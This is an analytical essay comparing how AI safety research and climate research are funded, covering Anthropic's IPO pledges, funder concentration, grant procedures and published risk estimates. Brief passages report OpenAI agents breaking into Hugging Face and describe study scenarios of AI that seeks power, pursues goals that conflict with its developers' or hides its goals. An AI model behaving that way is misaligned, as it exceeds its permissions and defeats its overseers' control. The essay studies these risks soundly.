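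AI safety also suffered a sudden loss of funding in November 2022, when the FTX Future Fund closed. The fund depended on the fortune of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. He had promised to give his wealth away through effective altruist channels but lost all of it when FTX collapsed (Dina 2026, *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*). A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. The essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that the loss left the field more dependent on Coefficient Giving. The money disappeared because FTX collapsed, not because a funder had lost interest in AI safety or objected to a result, and no legislature could restore it.

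Moskovitz and Tallinn, the two largest surviving donors, made their first fortunes outside AI. Tallinn then led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. He has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He has conceded that critics have a fair point when they ask why someone worried about AI would invest in it. Moskovitz was also among the earliest investors, and attended Anthropic's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

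In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their Anthropic stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit. Their spokesman told The New York Times that they did so to avoid profiting personally from a sale, but would not name the nonprofit, according to an extract in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). The transfer removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the couple's philanthropy still depends partly on Anthropic's share price, which affects how much the nonprofit can eventually give away. Outsiders cannot work out how much future AI safety funding depends on the stake without knowing which nonprofit holds it.

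### Anthropic's listing and the new pledges

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after selling shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, and a separate private sale raised another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Huamani's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) put the company's market value at $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. On the second day the shares fell back to near $83 before closing at $88.91, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

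Those movements matter to charities because Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, gives their combined holding as about 1.69 billion shares, so the value of the pledge is

0.8 × 1.69 billion × share price

The founders' pledges were worth about $79 billion in October, at the last private price. They were worth $112 billion at the offer price and about $120 billion at the close of the second day of trading, though no founder had promised anything more. Each $1 change in the share price changes the total by $1.35 billion, which is more than all the AI safety funders on Manifund's list combined gave in 2025.

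The pledges do not commit any money to AI safety. Anthropic's listing documents describe them as voluntary and revocable, and do not specify who will receive the money or when. As Sataua notes, a founder could give away 98% of those shares and still have a say over the special share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, so the founders would lose little control by donating.

Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, about $75 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company named AI's effect on jobs as one possible use and said its safety research would continue in-house. Researchers at independent nonprofits may therefore receive little from the fund. They may receive more from Anthropic's 5,300 employees, about half of whom take part in the company's donation-matching scheme.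 Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

OpenAI is different because a charity already holds the shares. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company, a stake Olson valued at about $130 billion in October, and can appoint its board. Manifund expects $250 million from the foundation in 2026, about 0.2% of the stake's value. If the foundation gave 1% a year to AI safety, it would spend $1.3 billion annually and could overtake Coefficient Giving. The largest funder of outside research on AI's dangers would then control one of the companies being studied.

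Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan points out that this is a modelled projection based on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe reached a similar figure, at least $37 billion, in an essay in May. Both estimates cover giving to all causes, but if 5% of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would gain $2 billion a year, more than Manifund's estimate of the field's total philanthropic funding in 2026.

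People who study or handle large donations are more cautious. The historian Benjamin Soskis says in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, says that spending philanthropic money well is hard and does not follow from having it.

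Berger also told an audience in July that he did not expect Coefficient Giving to be overwhelmingly dominant as the new money arrived. If he is right, funding will be less concentrated in one funder. But if hundreds of new donors all made their money at Anthropic or OpenAI, the field would depend more on the value of those two companies than it did when Moskovitz's Facebook fortune paid for most of it.

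### What shareholders stand to gain

Parker Thayer, the researcher who called Jacob Coxon's resignation a publicity operation, treated Moskovitz's and Tallinn's investments as grounds for suspicion. But a donor who wanted Anthropic's shares to rise would want customers to trust AI and governments to leave it alone, and a successful campaign to slow AI down would work against both. Moskovitz's comments on the listing are also hard to explain if his motive was money. He told The New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." A nonprofit now holds their stake, so the statement could not cost him much personally, but it hardly helped the nonprofit.

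Alarm could still be profitable for one company even if it hurt the industry. Strict safety rules might keep out smaller rivals, and a reputation for caution might win customers. Warnings about what AI could do also advertise its power, which is close to Kayser-Bril's argument that talk of existential risk serves the AI companies.

If frightening people helped sell shares, Anthropic would have had reason to emphasise AI's dangers to prospective shareholders. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and is himself worried about existential risk, read the company's filing closely. He concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". This is one reader's judgement of a document worded by lawyers, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did talk about AI's risks at the opening bell. But it suggests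 that investors' money discourages the company from raising alarm, and Huamani likewise describes new pressure from shareholders to put profit first.

Philanthropic money that comes from AI shares could pull grantees in the same direction. A nonprofit might soften its criticism of Anthropic if it hoped for grants from Anthropic's founders, employees or early investors. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* identifies Tallinn as the main funder of SaferAI, which rates twelve AI companies on how they manage risk. An Anthropic researcher also sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on the rating method. Anthropic consistently comes first in the ratings, which could be due to bias or to Anthropic being the most careful of the twelve. But SaferAI has also lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The downgrades are better evidence of whether SaferAI is biased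 than the ranking is, since a rater protecting its funder's investment could easily have left the score alone.

The essay also found no conflict-of-interest policy published by SaferAI. It objects that donors, raters and companies are too close, whether or not this has biased any result. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. The essay reports no evidence that his job has influenced Coefficient Giving's grants. The essay should be read with some care because it puts Coefficient Giving's total grants across all causes at $336 million, while Pollard reports more than $8 billion.

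Money from AI shares could distort which company gets the blame without changing how dangerous the field as a whole says AI is. A group that depended on Anthropic money could keep warning loudly about existential risk while recommending that a careful company, such as Anthropic, build the most powerful systems first. It might also scrutinize Anthropic's competitors more closely. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help investigate. Redwood's largest funder draws on money from a couple who were early investors in Anthropic, though nothing suggests that this affected Redwood's findings.

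Climate research has no close counterpart to this. Taxes on the whole American economy fund NOAA, and the Treasury collects about the same amount whether forecasts of warming are mild or severe.

### A crash in AI shares

In October 2026 Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, wrote a set of questions for a meeting on AI safety strategy and collected comments from about five people who knew the field. The first question in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen 2026) was how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Anthropic's model Claude had put the chance at 10%, and said they would have guessed higher themselves. Both estimates are little more than hunches, but a 10% chance of such a loss is large enough to plan for.

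An 80% fall from the offer price would reduce the Anthropic founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $22 billion. It would also hurt the OpenAI Foundation, and Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI. Any shares Moskovitz still holds in Meta would be a poor hedge, since Meta builds AI systems too. If AI shares supplied half of the field's income, and donors cut their giving in proportion to their losses, an 80% crash would remove 40% of that income at once.

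The effective number of funders does not capture this, because it ignores whether funders get into trouble together. A small extension does. Suppose that every funder's giving varies from year to year by the same percentage, and that the correlation between any two funders is ρ, which is 0 if their fortunes are unrelated and 1 if they move in lockstep. The field's total income is then as steady as if it came from

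1 / (H + ρ(1 − H))

equal and unrelated funders, where H is the concentration index. With ρ = 0 this is the ordinary effective number, which was 3.0 for AI safety philanthropy in 2026. With ρ = 0.5 it falls to 1.5. Adding donors helps surprisingly little: a hundred equal donors with a correlation of 0.5 give the field the steadiness of only two unrelated ones. The value of 0.5 is purely illustrative, as the donors do not publish their portfolios.

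The same formula applies to the American climate agencies. They amounted to four effective funders in 2023 by USGCRP's figures, but an administration that tried to cut them all at once would push ρ towards 1 and the effective number towards one. The correlation should be much lower across countries, because a new American president does not change the government of Japan. In the earlier hypothetical of eleven governments, a correlation of 0.1 lowers the effective number of funders only from 3.6 to 2.9.

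One of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might not matter much, because funding would be "worth much less in that world". If AI shares collapsed because the technology had stalled, the danger would presumably be less urgent too. On that view, it makes sense for a safety donor to own AI shares, since they are worth the most when AI is advancing fastest and the research is most needed.

That works only if the shares fall because AI has become less dangerous. They could also fall because a government shuts down Anthropic in favour of another developer, which is Chen's example, or because of a price war between AI companies, which could wipe out their profits while making powerful systems cheaper and more common. In both cases safety researchers would lose their funding while the systems they study kept improving. Rebuilding would also be slow. Santer says a friendlier government could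 not quickly bring back the American climate scientists who have lost their jobs, and a dispersed AI safety team would be no easier to reassemble.

Reserves can carry an organisation through a bad year. Redwood Research reported revenue of about $10 million in 2023 and only $22,060 in 2024, according to the tax filings cited in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The essay presents the drop as a sign of fragility, but funders may not have withdrawn any support, since nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as income in the year they receive it. Redwood kept working in 2024 and spent $2.9 million. Its remaining $6.5 million in assets would have lasted a little over two years at that rate.

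## How grants are chosen and where risk estimates enter

Climate scientists who apply to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) do not have to say how dangerous climate change is, and the NSF has no official estimate of the danger. Several funders of AI safety research have published an estimate of the risk from AI, or at least a firm belief about it, and they use it when choosing grants. How much a funder's view of the risk matters depends on the selection procedure, especially on who judges the applications.

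### An open call at the National Science Foundation

NSF usually chooses grants through an open call with peer review. A programme officer, the staff member responsible for one area of research, sends each proposal to other researchers. Some write separate reviews, while others meet as a panel to discuss a batch of proposals. *Chapter III* of NSF's rules, which covers review, sets two criteria. Intellectual merit is a proposal's potential to advance knowledge, and broader impacts are its potential to benefit society.

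NSF's reviewers only advise; programme officers recommend whether to fund or decline a proposal, and another official then checks the business side, according to *Merit Review*, an archived NSF guide from 2013. In fiscal 2025, NSF reported evaluating 43,532 proposals across all fields, collecting 197,242 reviews and making 8,377 competitive awards. This is about 4.5 reviews per proposal and a success rate of 19%. With such a low success rate, one hostile review can badly hurt an applicant's chances.

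Neither criterion concerns how bad global warming will be, and a study likely to lower the estimates could score very well on intellectual merit. Reviewers' beliefs about warming can still affect how they judge the second criterion, broader impacts, because someone who expects severe warming will probably see more benefit in studying it. But the National Science Board (2025), which oversees NSF, found that this criterion usually counts for less. In its survey of NSF staff, 61% gave more weight to intellectual merit and only 5% gave more to broader impacts. Nearly all found it clear how to judge intellectual merit, compared with just over half for broader impacts.

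In December 2025 NSF cut the minimum number of reviews from three to two, one of which may come from its own staff if it cannot find outside reviewers. In a memo to staff, NSF (2025) cited a smaller workforce and a backlog from a 43-day government shutdown. Programme officers may now recommend an award without a panel discussion, and panellists can no longer insist on discussing a proposal that the officer has set aside. McKenzie (2026), in *FYI science policy briefs*, reported that critics worry NSF will become worse at picking the best proposals.

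The change could help or hurt unpopular ideas. Suppose 30% of reviewers would reject a proposal because they dislike its premise, and one such rejection is enough to stop it. The proposal would get past three reviewers 34% of the time and past two reviewers 49% of the time. But programme officers now have more power, and one who also disliked the premise could more easily act on that dislike.

The government's view of the risk can also affect which grants are chosen. An August 2025 executive order requires political appointees to check that grants fit the president's priorities and treats peer reviewers' recommendations as advisory. NSF revised its grant rules in December partly to follow that order, according to UCSF, a University of California campus that receives federal grants. An administration that regards climate research as alarmist can therefore act on that belief without stating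 or defending a probability.

### Solicitations with a fixed topic

Mission agencies decide more of what will be studied before anyone applies. NASA gathers most of its calls for science proposals in a collection known as ROSES. Each call has its own subject, such as the analysis of measurements from a particular satellite. Outside scientists judge the proposals' merit, but the proposals must also be relevant to NASA's objectives. NOAA likewise scores relevance to the programme's goals alongside scientific merit, so at either agency an excellent proposal on a different subject fails.

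A funder can choose a research topic without determining the result. If NASA asks for measurements of the Greenland ice sheet, it assumes the ice is worth measuring, but the satellite will record thickening just as well as thinning. A call for research on the damage from heat waves is more restrictive. Someone who wants to study how many lives milder winters save may have to find funding elsewhere, and reviewers who see only the heat wave proposals cannot correct the omission.

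Michaels's imagined chain of pressure from Congress to department heads is most plausible in the choice of topics, because the officials who choose them need money from the politicians above them. But such pressure can also remove topics, as the administration's attempts to end NOAA's climate programmes show.

### How Coefficient Giving finds its grantees

Coefficient Giving usually starts with a person or an organisation rather than a call. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages:

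1. A member of staff, the investigator, identifies a possible grantee, arranges a conversation and writes up the idea for senior colleagues.
2. If they agree, the investigator looks into it in depth, typically for one to three months. This takes about 20 hours of the grantee's time.
3. The investigator makes the case to senior staff, who decide whether to give conditional approval.
4. Coefficient Giving recommends the grant to the body that will pay, such as Good Ventures, which carries out legal checks and gives formal approval.
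5. After payment the investigator may ask for updates, commonly every six months. Most grantees do not have to write formal reports.

More than 99.5% of the grants that receive conditional approval are eventually paid, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. The fourth stage therefore provides almost no independent check on the choice. The donors still influence it, because staff know which areas Good Ventures has refused to fund and have little reason to spend three months investigating one of them.

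The investigator's judgement now carries even more weight. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving reported that a typical grant for AI safety or biosecurity needed active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It had recently approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. NSF, by comparison, aims to give 75% of its applicants a decision within six months, according to FASEB's *Washington Update* (2026), a newsletter from a federation of biology societies.

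Speed matters a lot if AI is advancing quickly, and a funder that waits for applications will never fund an organisation that nobody has thought of starting. Coefficient Giving regards creating such organisations as part of its job. It has also long preferred to search for opportunities itself. When it was called Open Philanthropy, it told applicants that it expected to find most opportunities through "proactive searching and networking" and to fund very few unsolicited proposals.

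When a funder chooses whom to approach, nobody can calculate a success rate for the people it never approached. NSF can report a 19% success rate because it also counts the applicants it turned down. If Coefficient Giving funds few researchers who think the danger from AI is small, an outsider cannot tell whether its staff rejected such researchers, never contacted them, or looked hard and found no good candidates.

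### Calls that begin with the danger

Coefficient Giving also runs open calls, which show more clearly how its beliefs affect its choice of grants. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), published when the organisation was called Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million over five months for technical work. Anyone could start an application with a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas, starred its eight favourites, and warned that three others faced a high bar. It admitted that the list favoured areas its evaluators already knew.

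Open Philanthropy also set out two scenarios behind its list of topics. In one, AI agents with roughly human abilities develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. In the other, AI systems become far more capable than people, and today's safety techniques stop working on them. Applicants might have to explain how their proposals related to these scenarios. NASA also fixes topics in advance, but it asks outside scientists to judge the proposals, whereas Open Philanthropy relied mainly on its own evaluators.

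One of the three areas with a high bar was conceptual research on what the risks from powerful AI are and how to think about them. Open Philanthropy explained that reasoning well about this is extremely hard. That is a fair reason for caution, since weak speculation is easy to produce. But this is also the kind of research most likely to show that the funder's scenarios are wrong.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, opened with the funder's belief that AI could soon (for example, within 15 years) cause catastrophic harm. The first criterion was whether a project had a plausible strategy for reducing the risk of a global catastrophe. Coefficient Giving told applicants that knowing its perspective on AI would probably improve their chances, but said it expected many strong applicants to hold very different views from its staff.

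The call invited some kinds of criticism, including research on how strong the evidence is for important claims about risk and research arguing that a proposed policy would be unwise. But critics still had to explain how their work would make a catastrophe less likely, which is difficult for someone who thinks no catastrophe is coming, though easy for someone who thinks the field is preparing for the wrong one. Coefficient Giving later closed the call so that its staff could spend more time finding gaps themselves.

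Some climate foundations, like cause-driven funders of AI safety, choose research that serves a goal they already hold. A climate scientist can avoid those foundations and apply to NSF or another government agency, but an AI safety nonprofit that avoids cause-driven funders gives up most of the philanthropic money in its field.

### The S-process

Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund lets several people choose grants separately through its S-Process (the "S" stands for simulation). *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve recommenders, the people who evaluate applications. Six worked on a Main Track, three on a Freedom Track and three on a Fairness Track.

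Each recommender estimates how valuable the next dollar would be to each applicant, given what the applicant already has. Suppose a recommender thinks the first $100,000 for group A would do twice as much good per dollar as money for group B, but that anything more for A would do very little. With $200,000 to allocate, they would give $100,000 to each. The recommenders discuss their figures and revise them. Tallinn enters similar figures for the recommenders to show how far he wants to defer to each, and software simulates how the money would be divided. He can then adjust the final amounts.

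The 2025 round recommended $34.33 million. The amounts below, in thousands of dollars, show how differently the tracks treated some applicants. "Average" is a simulated recommender that gives all twelve people's views equal influence.

| Applicant | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| SecureDNA | 1,423 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
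| Lightcone Infrastructure | 1,245 | 26 | 0 | 40 | 1,311 |
| Palisade Research | 477 | 441 | 0 | 216 | 1,133 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 | 756 |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | 0 | 0 | 195 | 0 | 195 |

A recommender may give a zero because others have already met an applicant's needs, so a zero is not necessarily a rejection. The table still shows the procedure's main advantage, which is that a few enthusiastic recommenders can get an applicant funded even if the others are indifferent. At NSF, a proposal with lukewarm average reviews usually fails. An unusual project, including one that questions the field's assumptions, therefore has to persuade fewer people under this procedure than at NSF.

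Tallinn nevertheless decides how much each opinion counts. The fund had expected the Freedom and Fairness tracks, with three recommenders each, to recommend between $2 million and $4 million per track. Freedom ended up with almost $14 million, or 41% of the total, and Fairness with $1.8 million, or 5%. Other donors have some say over more than a quarter of the total, because Tallinn offered $9.7 million of it as matching pledges, which he pays only if they contribute.

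The recommenders differ in their views of AI risk, but several are well known for high estimates. Nate Soares, a Main Track recommender, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligent AI. He and Malo Bourgon, another Main Track recommender, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the largest recipient in the table. Nearly all of the institute's money came through the Freedom Track. In earlier rounds, recommenders with a conflict of interest involving an applicant could not discuss or fund it.

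Switching to ordinary peer review would not eliminate such conflicts, because AI safety is a small and rapidly changing field. FASEB reported that NSF has trouble recruiting reviewers in fields like this and plans to revise its conflict-of-interest rules in response.

### Where the funders wrote their estimates down

Open Philanthropy did more than most funders to explain its beliefs. Around 2019 it started a team for "worldview investigations", which examined the ideas behind its choice of causes. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined the team that year and later led it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he recalls an early summary of the hypotheses: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The hypotheses concerned when powerful AI would arrive, how quickly it would then improve, how much it would change the economy, and whether it could cause a catastrophe.

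The team wanted a thoughtful reader who distrusted Open Philanthropy's staff to be able to follow the reasoning and either accept it or point out a mistake. They followed the example of GiveWell, whose public reports show how it estimates the cost-effectiveness of charities that distribute mosquito nets. Carlsmith and his colleagues did not expect most people to read the AI reports closely, but they thought people should be able to.

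Carlsmith's own report on power-seeking AI, published in 2021, shows what this looks like in practice. He divided the argument for an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and have powerful abilities | 65% |
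| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that seek it but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

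Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He also published reviews by other researchers, whose estimates ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%, with Soares's the highest.

The steps make it easy to see how much a disagreement changes the final estimate. Someone who accepts every probability except the third, and lowers that from 40% to 10%, arrives at 1.3%. A known weakness of the method is that slightly underestimating each of the six probabilities makes their product much too low. The list also leaves out catastrophes that happen by other routes.

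Leaders in the field have given higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk asked attendees how likely it was that humans would go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Nobody answered below 5%, and nine people answered 70% or above, which pulled the mean above the median.

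The survey is good evidence of what these leaders believe, but it doesn't reliably measure how large the risk is, because people who consider the danger negligible rarely spend their careers on it. An attendee also complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas. The question also combined extinction with disempowerment. One respondent put the chance of extinction alone below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility.

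On average, the same leaders leaned slightly towards spending less on their most alarming scenario, a takeover by misaligned AI. Only 15% chose technical safety research when asked which areas most needed significantly more resources. These answers fit poorly with the idea that researchers give high risk estimates to attract grants, although many of those present worked on policy rather than technical research.

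### What a risk prior does to a grant

A simple example shows how much a prior can matter. Suppose that a $10 million grant reduces existential risk by one millionth of its size, and that 8 billion lives are at stake. The assumed effect is invented for illustration, and nobody knows how to measure the real one. If *p* is the probability of the catastrophe without the grant, the cost per expected life saved is

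$10,000,000 / (*p* × 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000) = $1,250 / *p*

| Risk prior | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 32 | $312,500 |
| 5% | 400 | $25,000 |
| 25% | 2,000 | $5,000 |

The lowest prior is close to the probability a group of outside forecasters gave for AI causing extinction by 2100. The middle is Carlsmith's original estimate, and the highest is the median from the leaders' survey. The three figures cover different outcomes and periods, so they are not strictly comparable.

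For comparison, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for new global health funds says that a $100 million fund meeting the organization's current standard should prevent about 20,000 deaths of children under five, or one death per $5,000. A funder with a 25% prior would find the imaginary AI grant exactly as good as the health fund. At 5% the AI grant would cost five times as much per life saved, and at 0.4% more than 60 times as much. With either of these lower priors, a funder who cared only about people alive today would choose the health fund.

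Assumptions about how much the grant reduces the risk and whether future generations count can matter just as much. If the grant reduced the risk by a ten-thousandth rather than a millionth, it would beat the health fund even at 0.4%. If the funder counted future generations, the lowest prior would be enough once about 500 billion lives were at stake. A high prior makes an AI grant easier to justify, but people with very low priors can reach the same decision if they are optimistic about the research or care a great deal about the distant future.

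Conversely, someone who accepts the 25% risk estimate can still reject the grant because they think the research probably won't work. Critics who attack only the funders' risk estimates overlook the estimate of how much a given piece of research reduces the risk, which may be the weakest number in the calculation.

### Open beliefs and hidden ones

Critics can argue with a published prior. They can challenge one of Carlsmith's six steps, for example, by substituting a different number and calculating how much the conclusion changes. An NSF reviewer who gives a proposal a low score for playing down global warming need not state a probability, and the applicant may never learn that a disagreement about risk was the reason. If Lindzen's story about Reginald Newell is accurate, that is roughly what happened, except that the reviewers were unusually frank about their reasons.

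But the contrast is easy to exaggerate. Climate agencies can draw on public assessments of warming and its effects, which scientists from many countries review. The hidden part is mostly how reviewers and officials use that evidence to decide which research is worth funding. Much of Coefficient Giving's selection is also hidden. Its general beliefs are public, but the write-up that persuaded a senior colleague to approve a particular grant is internal, and Carlsmith's report does not show how much his estimate influenced grant decisions.

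The prior may also shape the evidence that funders later use to check it, a harder problem that openness does not solve. For example, a funder with a 25% prior might support only researchers with estimates above 10%. If it surveys the field ten years later and finds a median of 25%, it might feel reassured, even though the survey mostly measured its own choices. Coefficient Giving does not impose such a rule, but a field that depends so heavily on its money cannot give it a fully independent second opinion.

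This worry applies more to some beliefs than to others. In September the head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving explained why powerful AI now seemed likely to arrive sooner, citing rapid progress in AI abilities, the rise of AI agents that write software, the revenue of AI companies, and personal experience of using AI every day. None of these depends much on what safety researchers conclude. The belief that powerful AI will arrive soon has therefore been tested against evidence that the funders did not control, while the belief that it will be dangerous depends more on experiments and arguments that they paid for.

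### Prizes for changing the funders' minds

Two funders paid people to disagree with them. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund published several of its estimates, including a 20% chance that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can, would arrive by 2043. It also estimated that if such AI arrived by 2070, there was a 15% chance that loss of control over it would lead to human extinction or drastically reduce humanity's potential. The fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that moved its estimates far enough in either direction.

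The fund's contest was an unusually direct answer to the charge that funders reward alarm, since anyone who persuaded the fund that it had greatly overestimated the danger could have won a large prize. The fund itself, however, would have judged whether it had been persuaded. It closed when FTX collapsed, before the deadline for entries, and never awarded the main prizes.

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest on similar questions in 2023. It awarded $225,000 to six entries, judging them on how much they contributed to its thinking. Winners did not have to change Open Philanthropy's estimate by a set amount. All six argued for lower estimates of risk or a later arrival of powerful AI. One pointed out that low long-term interest rates suggested investors did not expect AI to transform the economy within 30 years. Another argued that an AI trained by current methods was very unlikely to hide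 its real goals from its developers. A third argued that human evolution gave no reason to expect AI to escape control through a sudden leap in ability.

The result is evidence against the crudest version of the charge, because a major funder of AI safety gave prize money only to arguments against parts of its own case. It is much weaker evidence that those arguments affected its grants. Open Philanthropy warned that the judges did not endorse everything in the winning entries, and it did not announce a lower risk estimate with the results. The prize money was about 0.13% of the $168 million in AI safety commitments it reported for 2024.

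The funder's spending then rose sharply. This does not necessarily mean it ignored the winning entries, because AI improved very fast after 2023, which counted against the entries that predicted a long wait for advanced AI. The entries about whether AI would turn against its developers are harder to judge by events. The prizes also did not give the winners a lasting place in the field. A sceptic who won $50,000 for an essay would still need a funder willing to support several years of research.

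## Climate foundations that fund research for a cause

Besides government agencies, climate change has its own large cause-driven donors. *Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024) estimated that foundations and individuals gave between $9.3 billion and $15.8 billion in 2023 to climate mitigation, which means limiting warming, mostly by cutting emissions. Coefficient Giving put the range at $9 billion to $15 billion and estimated this was about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024.

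The factor of 20 is rough and already out of date. Foundations gave $4.8 billion of the 2023 total. The rest is an estimate of gifts from individuals, based on market research, and its high end is more than twice its low end. Giving has since grown in both fields, but much faster in AI safety. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) gives a range of $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion for climate mitigation in 2024, which is 6 to 10 times the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for AI safety in 2026. *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) puts the foundations' part at $6 billion, or about three times the AI figure. That is probably the fairer comparison, since Manifund's list is mostly foundations and funds.

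### What the money buys

Very little of this money pays for climate science. Foundations gave $16.4 billion to mitigation between 2019 and 2023, with the most going to clean electricity, forests, and food and agriculture. Esmaeili and colleagues do not report research separately. They put "general climate research" in a $2.0 billion category with seven other subjects, including health and sustainable lifestyles, so even if the whole category went to research, that would be only 12% of the total. Some research is counted under other headings, such as satellites that track methane leaks. There are also large exceptions, notably the Doerr family's $1 billion gift to Stanford University for a school of sustainability that does climate research.

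*Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years* (Nisbet, 2018) gives a more detailed breakdown. Nisbet, a communication researcher at Northeastern University, collected data on 2,502 grants, totaling $556.7 million, that 19 large foundations made between 2011 and 2015 for work in the United States.

| Purpose of the grants | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Communication, media and mobilising the public | 151.5 | 27% |
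| Renewable energy and efficiency | 140.3 | 25% |
| Policies to cut emissions or adapt to warming | 91.4 | 16% |
| Farming, land use and ecosystems | 72.6 | 13% |
| Limiting fossil fuels | 69.4 | 12% |
| Transport | 21.0 | 4% |
| Other low-carbon energy | 10.5 | 2% |

Six grants, worth $542,000, went to climate or atmospheric science, about 0.1% of the grant money Nisbet studied. The categories his main tables label as research add up to roughly $30 million, or 5%, and most of that paid for studies of policy, adaptation, clean energy and the effects of fracking. He chose the foundations for their influence on climate and energy policy, so a sample of science foundations would show more research. Still, these donors gave very little to climate scientists if their aim was to buy alarming findings.

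### Design to Win

Many of these foundations followed a common plan. In 2006 the Hewlett Foundation and several others hired a consulting firm, California Environmental Associates, to work out how donors could best limit global warming. Six foundations sponsored the resulting report, *Design to Win* (2007). The consultants surveyed existing research, interviewed more than 150 experts, and estimated how much each possible measure would cut emissions and what it would cost.

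California Environmental Associates aimed to keep warming below 2°C, which it calculated would require cutting yearly emissions in 2030 by 30 gigatons, about half of what the world was otherwise on course to emit. It chose measures that could cut 11 of those 30 gigatons, including a price on carbon, alternatives to coal, and stricter standards for buildings and vehicles. Foundations were then spending about $210 million a year on climate change, and it asked for about $600 million more. The largest item, at $90 million to $100 million a year, was making new buildings and appliances more efficient.

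The plan's budget has no line for basic climate science. The consultants took their science from published work, including reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They wrote in alarmed language, warning that the battle "could be lost in the next decade", but a reader who doubted them could check the evidence in reports the sponsors had not commissioned.

Hewlett, Packard and McKnight then committed more than $1.1 billion to a new organisation, ClimateWorks, to carry out the plan. Hal Harvey, who sat on the plan's steering committee for Hewlett, became its chief executive. The Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics* describes *Design to Win* as a report by "scientists", which gives a consulting firm's strategy more authority than it should have. Scientists did advise the firm but, according to a disclaimer, did not necessarily share its views.

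ClimateWorks and the older Energy Foundation, which a group of foundations set up in 1991, collect money from other foundations and distribute it. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, ClimateWorks had taken in $1.3 billion since 2008 and the Energy Foundation $940 million over the same period. Pooling money this way avoids duplicated effort, but several donors can end up handing their decisions to the same staff.

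If the 19 foundations in Nisbet's sample are counted separately, the concentration index is 0.09, equivalent to 11 effective funders, compared with 1.85 for AI safety in 2025. But eight of the 19 belonged to the *Design to Win* alliance and supplied 61% of the money. Counting those eight as one funder reduces the effective number to 2.5.

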